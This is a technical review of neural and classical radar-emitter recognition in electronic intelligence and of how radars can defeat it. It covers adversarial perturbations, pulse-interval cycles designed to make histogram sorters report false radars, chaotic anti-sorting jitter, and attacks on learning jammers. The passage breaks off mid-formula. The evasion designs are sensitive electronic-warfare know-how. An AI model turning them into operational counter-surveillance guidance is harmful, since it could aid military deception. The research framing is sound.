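# Adversarial attacks on neural networks that recognise radars in electronic intelligence

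## How a receiver gets from pulses to the name of a radar

Electronic intelligence (ELINT) is the interception and analysis of signals that are not communications, mostly those from radars. A radar transmits pulses of radio energy and times their echoes. A good receiver can often pick up these pulses from beyond the radar's own detection range, because the signal has to survive the trip only one way. Ships, aircraft and satellites carry receivers for this purpose. When the radar must be identified at once, to warn a crew that it is tracking them, the work is usually called electronic support measures (ESM). Both ELINT and ESM identify the type of radar and the mode it is working in, and sometimes the individual set.

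Engineers traditionally identified radars with hand-written rules and tables of known radars. Much recent research instead uses neural networks, which learn from examples how to sort pulses and classify radars. A small, deliberate change to an input can make such a network misclassify it. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and this weakness is best known from image recognition. In ELINT, the radar's operator has a motive to cause such errors and also controls what the radar transmits and when. The operator could vary the radar's pulse timing, waveform or behaviour until the network misidentifies it. Nearly all the open evidence on such attacks comes from simulation or laboratory recordings, and judging it requires some knowledge of what a receiver does with a pulse.

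### Detection and the pulse descriptor word

A hypothetical radar transmits at 9.4 GHz, in 1 µs pulses that start 1,000 µs apart. That spacing is the pulse repetition interval (PRI), and the range the radar needs limits how short its designers can make it. An echo that returns within 1,000 µs has travelled at most 300 km out and back, so the radar can place targets without ambiguity up to 150 km away. A shorter PRI would reduce that range.

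The receiver has to work out these numbers from the signal it picks up. Its antenna receives a band of frequencies, and a converter turns the voltage into a stream of samples. Each sample is a pair of values, in-phase and quadrature (I and Q), which together give the strength and phase of the wave at one instant. Most of the stream is noise, so a detector looks for places where the power rises above a threshold. It usually sets the threshold relative to the surrounding noise, which keeps the rate of false alarms steady. For *BladeSEI*, a set of radar pulses recorded in a laboratory, White, Jones and colleagues (2026) ran a basic detector of this kind on a receiver that delivered 120 million I/Q pairs a second. At that rate, one pulse from the invented radar fills 120 pairs.

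Sorting millions of pulses in that form would be slow, so the receiver reduces each one to a short record called a pulse descriptor word (PDW). Agnihotri and Kaur (2026), in *Physics-Guided Deep Metric Learning with Continuous Time Embeddings*, give the standard five values: arrival time, frequency, pulse width, angle of arrival and amplitude. Wilson, in the engineering paper *It's a Complex World 'Radar Deinterleaving'*, describes a variant with separate start and end frequencies. He calculates that if 50-nanosecond pulses fill 80 per cent of the time, 160-bit records need a link of 2.5 gigabits a second.

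Three milliseconds of listening might produce these records:

| Pulse | Arrival time (µs) | Frequency (MHz) | Width (µs) | Direction (°) | Amplitude (dBm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000.0 | 9,400.1 | 1.00 | 47 | −52 |
| 2 | 20,412.6 | 9,371.5 | 0.25 | 51 | −60 |
| 3 | 21,000.0 | 9,399.8 | 1.01 | 46 | −52 |
| 4 | 22,000.1 | 9,400.2 | 0.99 | 47 | −51 |
| 5 | 22,262.6 | 9,371.3 | 0.26 | 50 | −61 |
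| 6 | 23,000.0 | 9,399.9 | 1.00 | 47 | −52 |

Pulses 1, 3, 4 and 6 come from the invented radar. The other two come from a second invented radar in nearly the same direction. The last digits vary because of measurement error. The table doesn't include the PRI, because it is measured between pulses. It also doesn't show how the frequency or phase changed during a pulse.

### Deinterleaving

Deinterleaving sorts the mixed stream into one pulse train per emitter. With six pulses, a reader can do this by eye. The gaps between successive rows are about 413, 587, 1,000, 263 and 737 µs, which show no obvious pattern. Without the two pulses that don't belong to the train, the gaps are 1,000.0, 1,000.1 and 999.9 µs, so the PRI is about 1,000 µs.

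Sorting pulses by radar is hard mainly because the number of radars is not known in advance. *The Intelligent Evolution of Radar Signal Deinterleaving* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review, describes direction as the usual first basis for sorting, because emitters are mostly in different places. Clustering by frequency and pulse width divides the pulses further, and histograms of arrival-time differences reveal the intervals between pulses. Wilson ran a simple clustering program on a real two-second capture and got around 120 clusters. One such cluster can contain several radars of the same type, which a later stage has to separate by timing. Conversely, a radar whose parameters vary tends to produce several clusters, so Wilson recommends a further pass to merge nearby clusters.

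Neural networks have been used at this stage to sort sequences of PDWs. Agnihotri and Kaur's model is a transformer, a network that weighs every item in a sequence against the others. It reads 256 successive PDWs at a time and turns each pulse into a list of 128 numbers, which should be close to the lists for other pulses from the same emitter. An ordinary clustering program then groups the pulses. Agnihotri and Kaur tested the model on a public benchmark of simulated pulse trains, which Gunn, Hosford and colleagues (2026) released in *The Turing Synthetic Radar Dataset*. The model scored 0.58 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned pulses. On easier simulated streams with five emitters, it scored about 0.83.

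In that study's benchmark windows, which held nine active emitters on average, the model output about 19. A network of this kind therefore already splits single radars in two without an attack, so anyone claiming that an attack causes splitting has to show more of it than this baseline. In a separate comparison, the model scored 0.87 when it received each pulse's arrival time in microseconds and 0.37 when it received only the pulse's position in the sequence. Timing evidently carries much of the information, and a radar can change its timing in software.

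A network can also separate radar signals before any PDWs exist. *Blind Source Separation of Radar Signals in Time Domain Using Deep Learning* (Hinderer, 2022) adapts methods for separating voices in audio recordings to the raw mixed signal. The method handles pulses that overlap in time and frequency, which a PDW would garble. This first version separates only two signals at once, and the tests with real signals ran through a cable.

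### Type and mode

Once the receiver has a clean train of pulses, it can try to identify the type of radar from their frequency, their width and, most importantly, how the interval between them behaves. The invented radar keeps its interval constant. Other radars let the interval jitter at random, slide steadily, wobble, hold one value for a while and then switch, or repeat a cycle of several values, which is called stagger. A radar that can do several jobs changes these settings with the job, so the same measurements also help the receiver work out the radar's mode, such as searching the sky or tracking one aircraft.

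In *Towards Radar Emitter Recognition in Changing Environments with Domain Generalization*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognise ten simulated emitters using only the sequence of intervals between pulses. Their results show that such recognition can be fragile even without an adversary. The training streams were missing 20 per cent of the radar's pulses and contained an average of 40 stray pulses for every 100 genuine ones that remained. A plain convolutional network got 92.5 per cent right under the same conditions, but only 48.2 per cent when half the pulses were missing and there were 80 strays for every 100 that remained. Their own method, which adds varied noise during training, got 72.6 per cent right in the harsher conditions.

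The best evidence from real signals comes from Zuo, Ren and Li (2026), in *A Masked Representation Alignment-Based Self-Supervised Learning Method for Radar Emitter Recognition*. They used satellite intercepts of shipborne and land-based radars, in three sets of 11 to 14 types each. At least two intelligence analysts labelled every sequence, using a database of known emitters. The network's input was a table of three values (PRI, frequency and pulse width) for each of 64 pulses, with each value rescaled to between 0 and 1. Accuracy was 99.25 per cent on a simulated set of five types and 86.68 per cent on the hardest real set. Two standard networks without the self-supervised pre-training scored below 85 per cent on all three real sets. Part of the drop in accuracy from simulated to real data may come from the larger number of types in the real sets.

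### Inside the pulse

The invented radar's pulse is a plain burst at one frequency. Many radars instead change the frequency or phase during the pulse, which is called intrapulse modulation. They do this because of how their own receivers work.

That receiver contains a matched filter, which slides a stored copy of the transmitted pulse along the incoming samples, multiplies the two point by point and adds up the products. The output peaks where the copy lines up with an echo, while the contributions from noise mostly cancel. The peak's height above the noise depends on the pulse's energy, not its shape. Its width is roughly one divided by the bandwidth, the range of frequencies that the pulse covers. The plain 1 µs pulse covers about 1 MHz, so its peak is about 1 µs wide and two targets less than 150 m apart blur together. One of the BladeSEI pulses lasts 50 µs and sweeps through 40 MHz.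 A matched filter compresses it into a peak about 0.025 µs wide, which separates targets about 4 m apart. The radar therefore gets the energy of a long pulse with the resolution of a short one, and it can transmit at lower peak power. Low-probability-of-intercept (LPI) waveforms use this lower peak power, spreading their energy in time or frequency so that they are hard for other people's receivers to detect or analyse.

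The intercepting receiver has no stored copy of the pulse, so it has to work out the modulation from the samples. Researchers mostly treat this as an image problem. They cut the pulse into short overlapping slices, measure the strength of each frequency in each slice, and plot the result as a spectrogram, with time along one axis and frequency along the other. The invented radar's pulse would appear as a short level line, and a frequency sweep appears as a slanted one. Phase codes leave only faint breaks in the line. *AIMC-Spec* (Cocks, Dreo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 30 simulated modulations around 9.5 GHz, all on single pulses. Networks tested on it recognised frequency modulation more reliably than phase modulation, especially in heavy noise.

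*RadarML* (White, Hosford and Ritchie, 2026) provides about two million pulses recorded over the air in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs reflections, along with an image network that takes spectrograms as input. Other models use the signal's samples directly. *ELC* (2026), for example, interleaves the I and Q values into one long list, cuts it into rows of 1,024 and feeds each row to the network. The difference matters to an attacker because most altered spectrograms don't correspond to any signal a transmitter could send, while an altered list of samples is at least a waveform that a transmitter might be able to send.

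Specific emitter identification, which tells individual transmitters apart by small hardware imperfections, also uses raw samples. In the BladeSEI recordings, a network could distinguish twelve radios of the same model when the signal was strong, but its accuracy was close to chance when the noise was as strong as the signal.

### The library match

At the end of the chain, the receiver has a summary of the pulse train, which Hinderer calls an emitter descriptor word: 9.4 GHz, 1 µs, constant interval of 1,000 µs, no modulation. The receiver compares this summary with a threat library, a stored table of known emitters and their modes, and reports the entry that fits. A network trained to name radar types takes over part of this job, and its training data is in effect its library. Qu and colleagues warn that a network that can choose only among the types it has seen will give a new type of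 radar the name of a known one. Open-set recognition instead allows the network to answer "unknown".

Across the chain, the radar's operator has a hand in almost everything the networks read:

| Stage | Typical input to the network | What the operator can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Deinterleaving | a window of PDWs from all emitters, or the raw mixture | interval, frequency and width from pulse to pulse |
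| Type and mode | the PDWs of one sorted train, often only PRI, frequency and width | the same, over a longer stretch |
| Waveform | a spectrogram or the I/Q samples of one pulse | frequency, phase and amplitude within the pulse |
| Individual set | I/Q samples of one pulse | the waveform, but not easily the hardware traits |

Direction is out of the operator's hands unless the platform moves. Amplitude depends largely on distance and on where the antenna points.

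### Adversarial examples and how to compute them

A classifier takes an input x, here a pulse or a list of PDWs, and returns scores for the possible classes. During training, a loss function L measures how badly the scores fit the true class y, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make L small. An attacker leaves the network alone and changes the input to make L large. The change is the perturbation δ, and the attacker solves

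maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where f is the network, ‖δ‖ measures the size of the perturbation and ε is the largest size allowed. Common measures of size are the biggest single change and the total energy. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, an early study of radio signals, state the same aim the other way round: find the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.

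The fast gradient sign method solves the problem crudely in one step. The gradient of L with respect to x shows, for every number in the input, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The attacker moves each number by ε in the direction that raises it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

To obtain a particular wrong answer, the attacker computes the loss for that answer and steps the opposite way, to make it small.

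Tiny changes to a pulse can fool a network because their effects can add up. The invented radar's pulse is 120 I/Q pairs, or 240 numbers. Suppose changing any one of them by one unit shifts the score for the right class by 0.5. Random changes of size 0.01 mostly cancel and shift the score by about 0.08, but if all 240 changes push the score the same way, it shifts by 1.2. A network can therefore work well despite a good deal of noise and still fail under a perturbation of the same strength.

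Real networks are not linear, so a direction that is right at the start may be wrong a little further on. The iterated form, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each one and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the permitted region:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₖ), y))),

where P is the pulling back. It often starts from a random point within the bound, and it is usually the stronger attack. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller used only the single step, on a network that told four communication modulations apart in simulated data. With ε = 0.1, accuracy fell from close to 100 per cent by 30 to 40 per cent on average. They did not test radar signals.

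Both methods need the gradient, and computing it requires the network itself. An attack with access to the target's weights and gradients is called a white-box attack, and one without that access is called a black-box attack. A black-box attacker has two main options. They can send the target many inputs and observe how its answers change, or they can train their own network on similar data, called a surrogate model, compute the perturbation on that, and hope that it also fools the target. A perturbation that fools a model it was not computed on is said to transfer. Transfer happens because networks that learn the same task from similar data tend to rely on similar features, but how often it happens has to be measured and cannot be inferred from the success rate on the surrogate.

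### The radar as attacker

In the standard image attack, the attacker alters an existing picture and tries to keep a human viewer from noticing. A radar operator has more freedom because the radar generates the whole signal. The change does not have to be invisible, though an analyst who inspects the intercept may well find an odd signal interesting. The signal must, however, still work as a radar signal.

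That limit does not correspond directly to ε, because a network like that of Zuo and colleagues takes every parameter as input on a scale from 0 to 1. If the scale for PRI runs up to 10,000 µs, a change of 0.01 looks negligible in a results table but means 100 µs. That could cut the invented radar's interval from 1,000 to 900 µs and its unambiguous range from 150 to 135 km. Uneven intervals also make it harder to measure speed, because many radars calculate it from phase changes over a run of evenly spaced pulses.

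Changes inside the pulse can degrade the radar much less. Suppose the radar adds a perturbation with a tenth of the pulse's amplitude and leaves its matched filter unchanged. For the same transmitted energy, the mismatch lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by at most about 1 per cent, and the radar can avoid even that by updating the filter's stored copy of the pulse. The perturbation has a larger effect on the sidelobes, the lower bumps that always appear on either side of the peak in the filter's output. It can add up to a tenth of the peak's height to them (20 decibels below the peak), which is enough to hide a small boat near a large ship. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller suggest judging radar perturbations by the receiver operating characteristic, the trade-off between detections and false alarms, but such a test on isolated targets would not detect this masking. Showing that the radar still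 works therefore requires several measurements, and a paper that reports only a small ε does not provide them.

The radar's operator does not see the receiver, often does not know that one is there, and never learns how it classified the radar. That rules out black-box attacks that depend on observing the network's outputs, except perhaps through rough signs such as a jammer switching on. White-box access would require a captured receiver or a leaked model. The realistic option is to use a surrogate model, which requires guessing the target's network type, input format and training data. White-box results are still useful for measuring how badly a network can fail, but they are little help in predicting what a radar could achieve from a hundred kilometres away.

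The signal also changes on its way to the receiver. *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition*, a survey by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), writes the received signal as r = G(Q, η) + n, where Q is the modulation, n is noise, and η covers everything else unknown at the receiver, including timing, phase, frequency shifts and reflections. The attacker does not know η either. A perturbation tuned to one alignment of samples may stop working if the receiver starts sampling a fraction of a microsecond later. A practical attack therefore has to raise the network's loss on average over many values of η. Tests that feed perturbed samples straight into the network do not measure whether it can.

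Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller described much of this situation in 2019 for a communications link. Their attacker is a transmitter that disguises one modulation as another so that a jammer with a neural network will not recognise its target, while the transmitter's partner must still be able to decode the message. In the radar case, the radar's matched filter takes the place of the partner. The difference is that a radar knows exactly what it sent and has no message to convey.

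### Secret intercepts and simulated ones

Recordings of real military radars are mostly secret. Agnihotri and Kaur attribute this to classification and export controls, and Wu and colleagues built their own data because emitter parameters are confidential. Gunn and colleagues say deinterleaving research has historically relied on proprietary data. Cocks and colleagues found that most waveform studies used private or internally generated data, often described in too little detail for anyone to repeat the experiment.

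Public substitutes have begun to appear. The Turing dataset holds 6,000 simulated pulse trains, with almost 3 billion pulses in total from 68 transmitter types. The average train contains pulses from 30 to 40 emitters. In the simulation, signals travel in straight lines without reflections. RadarML and BladeSEI contain recordings of real transmissions, but these came from laboratory radio equipment working near 2.4 GHz in an anechoic chamber. The satellite intercepts of Zuo and colleagues and Wilson's two-second capture are exceptions to the use of simulated or laboratory signals, but neither study involved an attack.

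The shortage is a particular problem for research on attacks. Agnihotri and Kaur list what simulated pulse streams leave out, including reflections and the distortions of receiver hardware. Any of these might weaken a finely tuned perturbation or make a network easier to fool. Measurements of transfer are affected most. If a researcher trains both the surrogate and the target on output from one simulator, the two networks share assumptions that a real operator and a real intelligence service would not share, so the measured rate of transfer is probably too high.

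## A pulse pattern that makes one radar look like two

A radar can deceive a pulse sorter that contains no neural network. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Radar Signal Deinterleaving Method Against Counterreconnaissance Deception Jamming*, analyse a repeating cycle of pulse intervals that makes a classical sorter report two radars instead of one, neither with the real radar's timing. The deception works because of the order of the sorter's steps.

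### Sorting with a histogram

A histogram sorter uses only arrival times, usually after the receiver has grouped the pulses by direction, frequency and width. It takes pairs of pulses, subtracts the earlier arrival time from the later one, and counts how many differences fall into each narrow bin. Pulses from the same radar are one or several successive intervals apart, so the same few differences recur and fill their bins, while the differences between pulses from unrelated radars can take any value and scatter across the histogram.

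The sorter then compares each bin with a threshold. In an observation of length S, a pulse train with a constant interval τ produces about S/τ differences equal to τ. A common threshold is therefore βS/τ, where β is between 0 and 1 to allow for missed pulses. Each bin above the threshold gives a candidate interval.

A full bin does not prove that a regular train exists, so the sorter has to look for one. It tries the candidate intervals from shortest to longest, searching each time for a train of pulses spaced at that interval. If it finds one, it removes those pulses from the stream and starts again with the rest. Otherwise, it moves on to the next candidate.

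H. K. Mardia published one version, the cumulative difference histogram (CDIF), in 1989. It counts the time differences between neighbouring pulses, then adds those between pulses two apart, three apart and so on to the same histogram. The sequential difference histogram (SDIF), which Milojević and Popović published in 1992, uses a separate histogram for each spacing and needs less computation. According to Xie and colleagues, histogram sorters are still widely used because they are simple.

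These sorters can handle an ordinary stagger. Suppose a radar repeats intervals of 200, 500 and 800 µs. Its frame period is then 1,500 µs, and its pulses fall at 0, 200, 700, 1,500, 1,700, 2,200 µs and so on. The differences 200, 500 and 800 µs all recur, but none of them leads to a train. For example, there is a pulse 200 µs after the first one, but none 200 µs after that. The search finds trains only at 1,500 µs, where there are three, starting at 0, 200 and 700 µs. Finally, the sorter compares trains that have the same interval. The gaps between these three add up to 1,500 µs, so it merges them into one staggered radar.

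### Two radars that do not exist

Now the radar shortens its third interval from 800 to 700 µs. These are the first nine pulses:

| Arrival time (µs) | Gap since the previous pulse (µs) | Train to which the sorter assigns it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | A |
| 200 | 200 | B |
| 700 | 500 | A |
| 1,400 | 700 | A |
| 1,600 | 200 | B |
| 2,100 | 500 | A |
| 2,800 | 700 | A |
| 3,000 | 200 | B |
| 3,500 | 500 | A |

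The pulses at 0, 700, 1,400, 2,100, 2,800 and 3,500 µs form a regular train with an interval of 700 µs. The frame period is now 1,400 µs, but the sorter tries the shorter candidate first and removes the 700 µs train. The remaining pulses, at 200, 1,600 and 3,000 µs, form a train with a constant interval of 1,400 µs. The merging step compares only trains with equal intervals, so it cannot rejoin the two. The sorter therefore reports two radars that do not exist, one with a constant interval of 700 µs and one with a constant interval of 1,400 µs, and both would then have to be matched against a threat library.

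Xie and colleagues give the general condition. Let one cycle consist of the intervals p₁, p₂, …, p_N, after which it repeats. The deception requires a starting point i and a number k, smaller than N, for which

pᵢ + … + pᵢ₊ₖ₋₁ = pᵢ₊ₖ + … + pᵢ₊N₋₁.

The two sides add up to one whole cycle, so each must equal half the frame period. Two pulses in every cycle are therefore exactly half a frame apart, and across cycles they form a train with a constant interval. Each of the other N − 2 pulses recurs only once per frame.

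A cycle needs at least three intervals to satisfy the condition, and if it has exactly three, one must equal the sum of the other two. A single interval cannot be divided into two groups. Two intervals would require p₁ = p₂, which is a constant interval, and the sorter would be correct to report it as one.

Longer cycles allow more variety. Intervals in the ratio 5:7:9:11 work because 5 + 11 = 7 + 9. The sorter extracts a train of pulses spaced 16 units apart and merges the remaining pulses into a false stagger of 12 and 20. A steadily sliding interval can also work, as in 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, where the first three intervals have the same sum as the last two. For an interval that varies as a sine wave, Xie and colleagues choose the phase so that the deviations cancel over half a cycle. They take their sliding examples from a 2016 paper by Zhang Baoqun, and the others are their own.

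To design such a cycle, the radar's engineers need to know that the receiver uses a histogram sorter that tests short candidates first. They do not need the receiver's data or any feedback from it, but the tests showed that its threshold matters.

### Counting the trains and checking the clock

The sorter that Xie and colleagues propose searches only for frame periods. For each candidate τ, it collects all pairs of pulses that are τ apart and computes their overlap rate and autocorrelation. The overlap rate is the combined length of the pairs divided by the length of the observation, or the number of times the pairs cover it. The autocorrelation is the number of pulses that end one pair and begin another, multiplied by τ/S.

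In the example, the pairs that are 700 µs apart lie end to end and cover the observation once, so both quantities are close to 1. At 1,400 µs, the pulses form three interleaved trains, so both quantities are close to 3. The sorter therefore skips 700 µs, extracts the three trains at 1,400 µs and merges them correctly. A radar with a constant interval of 1,000 µs still passes this filter because it contains two interleaved trains of 2,000 µs. The sorter treats it as a cycle of two intervals, finds that they are equal and relabels the radar as constant.

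Missed pulses lower both the overlap rate and the autocorrelation. If the receiver misses each pulse with probability ε, a pair is recorded only when both its pulses are, so N interleaved trains have an overlap rate of about N(1 − ε)². The autocorrelation depends on three recorded pulses and falls faster, to about N(1 − ε)³. Once the receiver misses more than a fifth of the pulses, a cycle of two intervals has an autocorrelation below 1. The difference between the two quantities, about Nε(1 − ε)², is then more useful. For a single train it never exceeds 0.15, while for two trains it stays at 0.25 or above when the loss is between 20 and 50 per cent. Xie and colleagues accept a candidate as a frame period if its autocorrelation exceeds 1 or if the difference exceeds 0.1774, a limit they set from simulated runs.

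The sorter must still decide which trains of equal interval belong together. The older check, whether the gaps add up, mistakes two constant radars with the same interval for one radar with a stagger of two. Xie and colleagues instead measure the delay from each pulse of one train to the following pulse of the other. If one timer produces both trains, the delay varies only by the small jitter of the intervals between them, but if two timers do, their errors accumulate separately and the delay wanders further and further.

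Their index for this is three times the standard deviation of the delay divided by its mean. Over 20 pulses with jitter of up to 0.2 per cent, the index averaged 0.0020 for trains from one timer and 0.0133 for trains from two. They set the limit at 0.0026, which wrongly accepted 0.5 per cent of unrelated pairs as related over 20 pulses. With five pulses, it wrongly accepted 16.8 per cent, so the sorter treats any two trains that overlap for fewer than 20 pulses as unrelated.

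The test assumes that timing errors accumulate from pulse to pulse. If a radar times its pulses with a stable crystal oscillator, each pulse is slightly early or late relative to a fixed schedule, and the errors do not accumulate. Two such radars set to the same interval could stay in step long enough to be mistaken for one.

### What the simulations found

All the results come from simulated pulse streams. These contained radar pulses and as many stray pulses as there were pulses in one of the interleaved trains (150 before losses). Arrival times had an error of 0.1 µs, and the sorters searched for intervals between 20 and 1,000 µs. For each type of cycle and each cycle length, Xie and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with 5 per cent of pulses missing and 1,000 with 20 per cent missing. They compared the new sorter with CDIF, SDIF and an earlier method from their own group, adding the clock test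 to all three so they too could merge the trains of a staggered radar.

The score was F1, but a pulse counted as correct only if the sorter also recovered the radar's true interval pattern. A sorter that splits one radar's pulses into two trains therefore scores 0, even though it loses none of them.

Every method scored above 95 per cent on cycles without equal sums. When the cycles had equal sums, CDIF and the group's earlier method scored 0 in every condition, while the new sorter scored at least 96.5 per cent.

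SDIF scored 76.5 per cent on the sliding cycle of six intervals when few pulses were missing and 98.4 per cent when more were. It scored at most 32.3 per cent on the other sliding cycles and at most 36.2 per cent on the staggered and sine-wave cycles. Xie and colleagues explain that a real constant train puts all its basic differences into one level of the histogram, whereas the false train spreads them over several. In the 200, 500, 700 example, half of the 700 µs differences are between neighbouring pulses and half are between pulses two apart. SDIF examines each level separately, so the false train sometimes stays below its threshold. When Xie and colleagues lowered the threshold enough to admit the false trains, SDIF's score also fell to 0, so a receiver tuned to detect weaker trains would be easier to deceive.

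The new sorter also handled two ordinary problems well. With half the pulses missing, it scored 98.6 per cent on constant-interval trains, against 97.8 for SDIF and 66.3 for CDIF. When a second radar had a constant interval equal to the first one's frame period, the sorter's lowest score was 95.3 per cent. But those streams held only two radars, far fewer than a typical pulse train in the Turing dataset contains.

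A radar designer who has read about the new method can probably get round it too. Every deceptive cycle in the tests contained only one false train at half the frame period, but a cycle can contain two. For example, intervals of 200, 500, 200, 100 and 400 µs put pulses at 0, 200, 700, 900 and 1,000 µs in a frame period of 1,400 µs. Two trains with 700 µs intervals then run through the stream, one starting at 0 and the other at 200 µs. Both quantities equal 2 at 700 µs, so the new sorter would accept that as a frame period. It would merge the two trains, which do share a clock, into a false stagger of 200 and 500 µs, leaving a constant train of 1,400 µs. Xie and colleagues did not try such a cycle. A sorter could guard against this by checking whether the trains it has already removed stay synchronised with those that remain, even when their intervals differ.

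### Hiding the pattern

Most earlier designs have the simpler aim of keeping the sorter from finding any pattern. The radar can jitter its pulse intervals at random, draw them from a chaotic sequence (one that looks random but comes from a fixed formula), or send extra pulses among the useful ones.

*Design of Multi-Parameter Compound Modulated RF Stealth Anti-Sorting Signals* (2022) reports a simulation of 1,000 pulses with chaotic intervals averaging 1,250 µs. A spread of 20 µs either way, or 1.6 per cent, kept every value in SDIF's first histogram below the threshold. With a spread of 15 µs either way, some values rose above it. By contrast, Qu and colleagues say histogram sorters usually fail when jitter reaches 10 to 15 per cent.

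The choice of threshold probably accounts for much of that gap. For the first level, the simulation used

T(τ) = a(E − 1)e^(−τ/kN),

where E is the number of pulses, N the number of bins, and a and k are constants that the operator tunes. With the chosen values (a = 0.8, k = 0.1, N = 5,000), the threshold at 1,250 µs is about 66 pulses. The design keeps its interval values at least 2 µs apart, so the wider spread has room for about 20 of them, with some 50 pulses each. The narrower one has room for about 15, with some 65 each, and chance variation pushes a few over the limit. The histogram bins were 0.5 µs wide. A receiver with bins of 40 µs would have collected nearly all the pulses in one or two of them.

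The same team compared chaotic intervals with plain random jitter over a much wider range, from 1,500 to 2,500 µs. Many bins crossed the threshold with random jitter, but only a few did with chaotic intervals. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Chaotic Mapping-Based Anti-Sorting Radio Frequency Stealth Signals*, found the same with a different chaotic formula. Both comparisons counted bins but didn't measure how many pulses a complete receiver would have assigned to the right radar, so they are weaker evidence than the F1 scores of Xie and colleagues.

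Besides aiding concealment, extra pulses can make the sorter report wrong intervals or intervals that no radar is using. An, Cheng and Zheng (2024) showed this in simulations in *重频组合脉冲干扰对雷达信号分选的影响分析* (an analysis of how combined-interval pulse jamming affects radar sorting). In *Design Technology of RF Stealth Radar Signal*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024) caused large errors in SDIF without extra pulses by making the interval jump widely from one group of pulses to the next.

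A radar can also appear as several before the sorter uses timing. In the 2022 study with the 1.6 per cent result, the simulated radar moved its frequency and pulse width between widely separated ranges, and the program that groups pulses by these parameters found three clusters from one radar. The clusters stay separate only if the centres of neighbouring ranges differ by at least half the sum of their widths. The simulation also let the direction of arrival jump in the same way, assuming that antenna technology makes this possible. A radar on a single platform cannot easily change its direction of arrival, so a receiver that measures direction well could recombine the three clusters.

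Neither these designs nor the sorters they target use neural networks, and the idea is older than the attacks on networks that classify radio signals. Zhang's equal-sum cycles and the method of mixing useful and disturbing pulses in *A Counter Reconnaissance Based on the Deinterleave of Constant PRI Pulse* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2016) both appeared three years before Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller's study. The designers studied how the sorting algorithm works and chose intervals that make one of its steps give the wrong answer, without computing gradients or training surrogate models. A neural sorter does not follow those steps, so it might not make the same mistake.

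### What the timing costs the radar

Xie and colleagues simulated the receiver's sorter but not the radar's own processing, so their results do not show how well a radar would work with these cycles. The short intervals are one drawback, because with a cycle of 200, 500 and 700 µs, an echo from beyond 30 km can arrive after the next pulse has gone out. A constant interval with the same average would raise that limit to 70 km.

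The intervals are this uneven because there are only three of them. Four intervals can satisfy the equal-sum condition while staying close together. For example, 900, 960, 1,040 and 1,100 µs work because the first and last add up to 2,000 µs, as do the middle two. They average 1,000 µs, and the shortest still gives an unambiguous range of 135 km. However, a sorter with a loose tolerance might read this cycle as a single jittered train and report only one radar.

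Uneven timing also makes it harder to measure speed from the echo's phase. Phase repeats after a full turn, so each interval limits the speed that the radar can measure without ambiguity. At 9.4 GHz, the limit is about 40 m/s for an interval of 200 µs and 11 m/s for one of 700 µs. A fast target therefore appears to move at different speeds at different intervals.

When a radar alternates between only two intervals, it can use the disagreement between their estimates to extend the range of speeds it can measure. *Beyond the Doppler Dilemma* (2026), a study of weather radar, describes the standard method. The radar makes one estimate from each interval, compares the difference between them with the difference that each possible number of full turns would produce, and picks the closest match. This is one reason why radars use stagger even when deception is not a goal.

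The harm is greater when the radar suppresses clutter, the unwanted echoes from ground, sea and rain. Sun and colleagues note that conventional radars generally need a constant interval between pulses to suppress clutter well. Adding pulses also makes echoes harder to process, because the extra pulses produce their own. *Design Principle of RF Stealth Anti-Sorting Signal Based on Multi-Dimensional Compound Modulation* (2022) lists this as a drawback of the approach.

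Chaotic intervals are the most demanding for the radar. Jia, Liu and colleagues found ordinary processing poorly suited to measuring speed with their 2022 signals, so they used compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from relatively few measurements by assuming that it has a simple structure. In a simulation with a single target at 65 km moving at 12 m/s, they measured 65.6 km and 12.5 m/s, about as close as the processing grid of 2.3 km and 0.8 m/s allowed. In a separate test, they used the technique to reconstruct a pulse of amplitude 1 from a quarter of its samples. The typical error was 0.027 when the signal was 30 decibels above the noise, but 0.2 at 10 decibels, so the method is least accurate for the weak echoes of small or distant targets.

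## Pulse parameters chosen to mislead a neural network

A trained network, unlike a histogram sorter, has no list of steps to study, so an attacker has to search for damaging parameters by calculation. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Jamming Decision-Making* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a radar facing a jammer controlled by a neural network. The radar adjusts its pulse parameters so that the jammer chooses badly. The jammer's network uses the pulses it observes to pick jamming actions, not to identify radars, so the case is closely related to ELINT recognition but not an example of it.

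### A jammer that learns

A jammer transmits noise or false echoes to keep a radar from finding its targets. It has to match its technique to what the radar is doing, and fixed rules for doing so are hard to write when the radar keeps changing mode. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error instead. It tries actions, receives a reward after each one and gradually forms a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on an observation. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the action.

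*Jamming Strategy Optimization through Dual Q-Learning Model against Adaptive Radar* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a simpler jammer of this kind. It uses Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. One learner picks the jamming mode and a second picks the pulse parameters for that mode, so each has fewer options to explore. The reward is an estimate of how well the jamming worked.

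*DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) warns that, in communication systems, small input errors can lead a learned policy to choose worse actions. Those errors come from imperfect sensors, whereas in the attack by Zhang and colleagues the radar's pulses are designed to cause them.

Unlike a silent ELINT receiver, a jammer reveals its decisions to the radar, which can record its own pulses together with the jamming that followed.

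### Imitation, gradients and clipping

The attack starts by building a surrogate agent from demonstration data, meaning recorded examples of the jammer's behaviour. The general technique is behaviour cloning. If the record contains observations sᵢ, each followed by an action aᵢ, the attacker trains a network π to minimise

−Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ),

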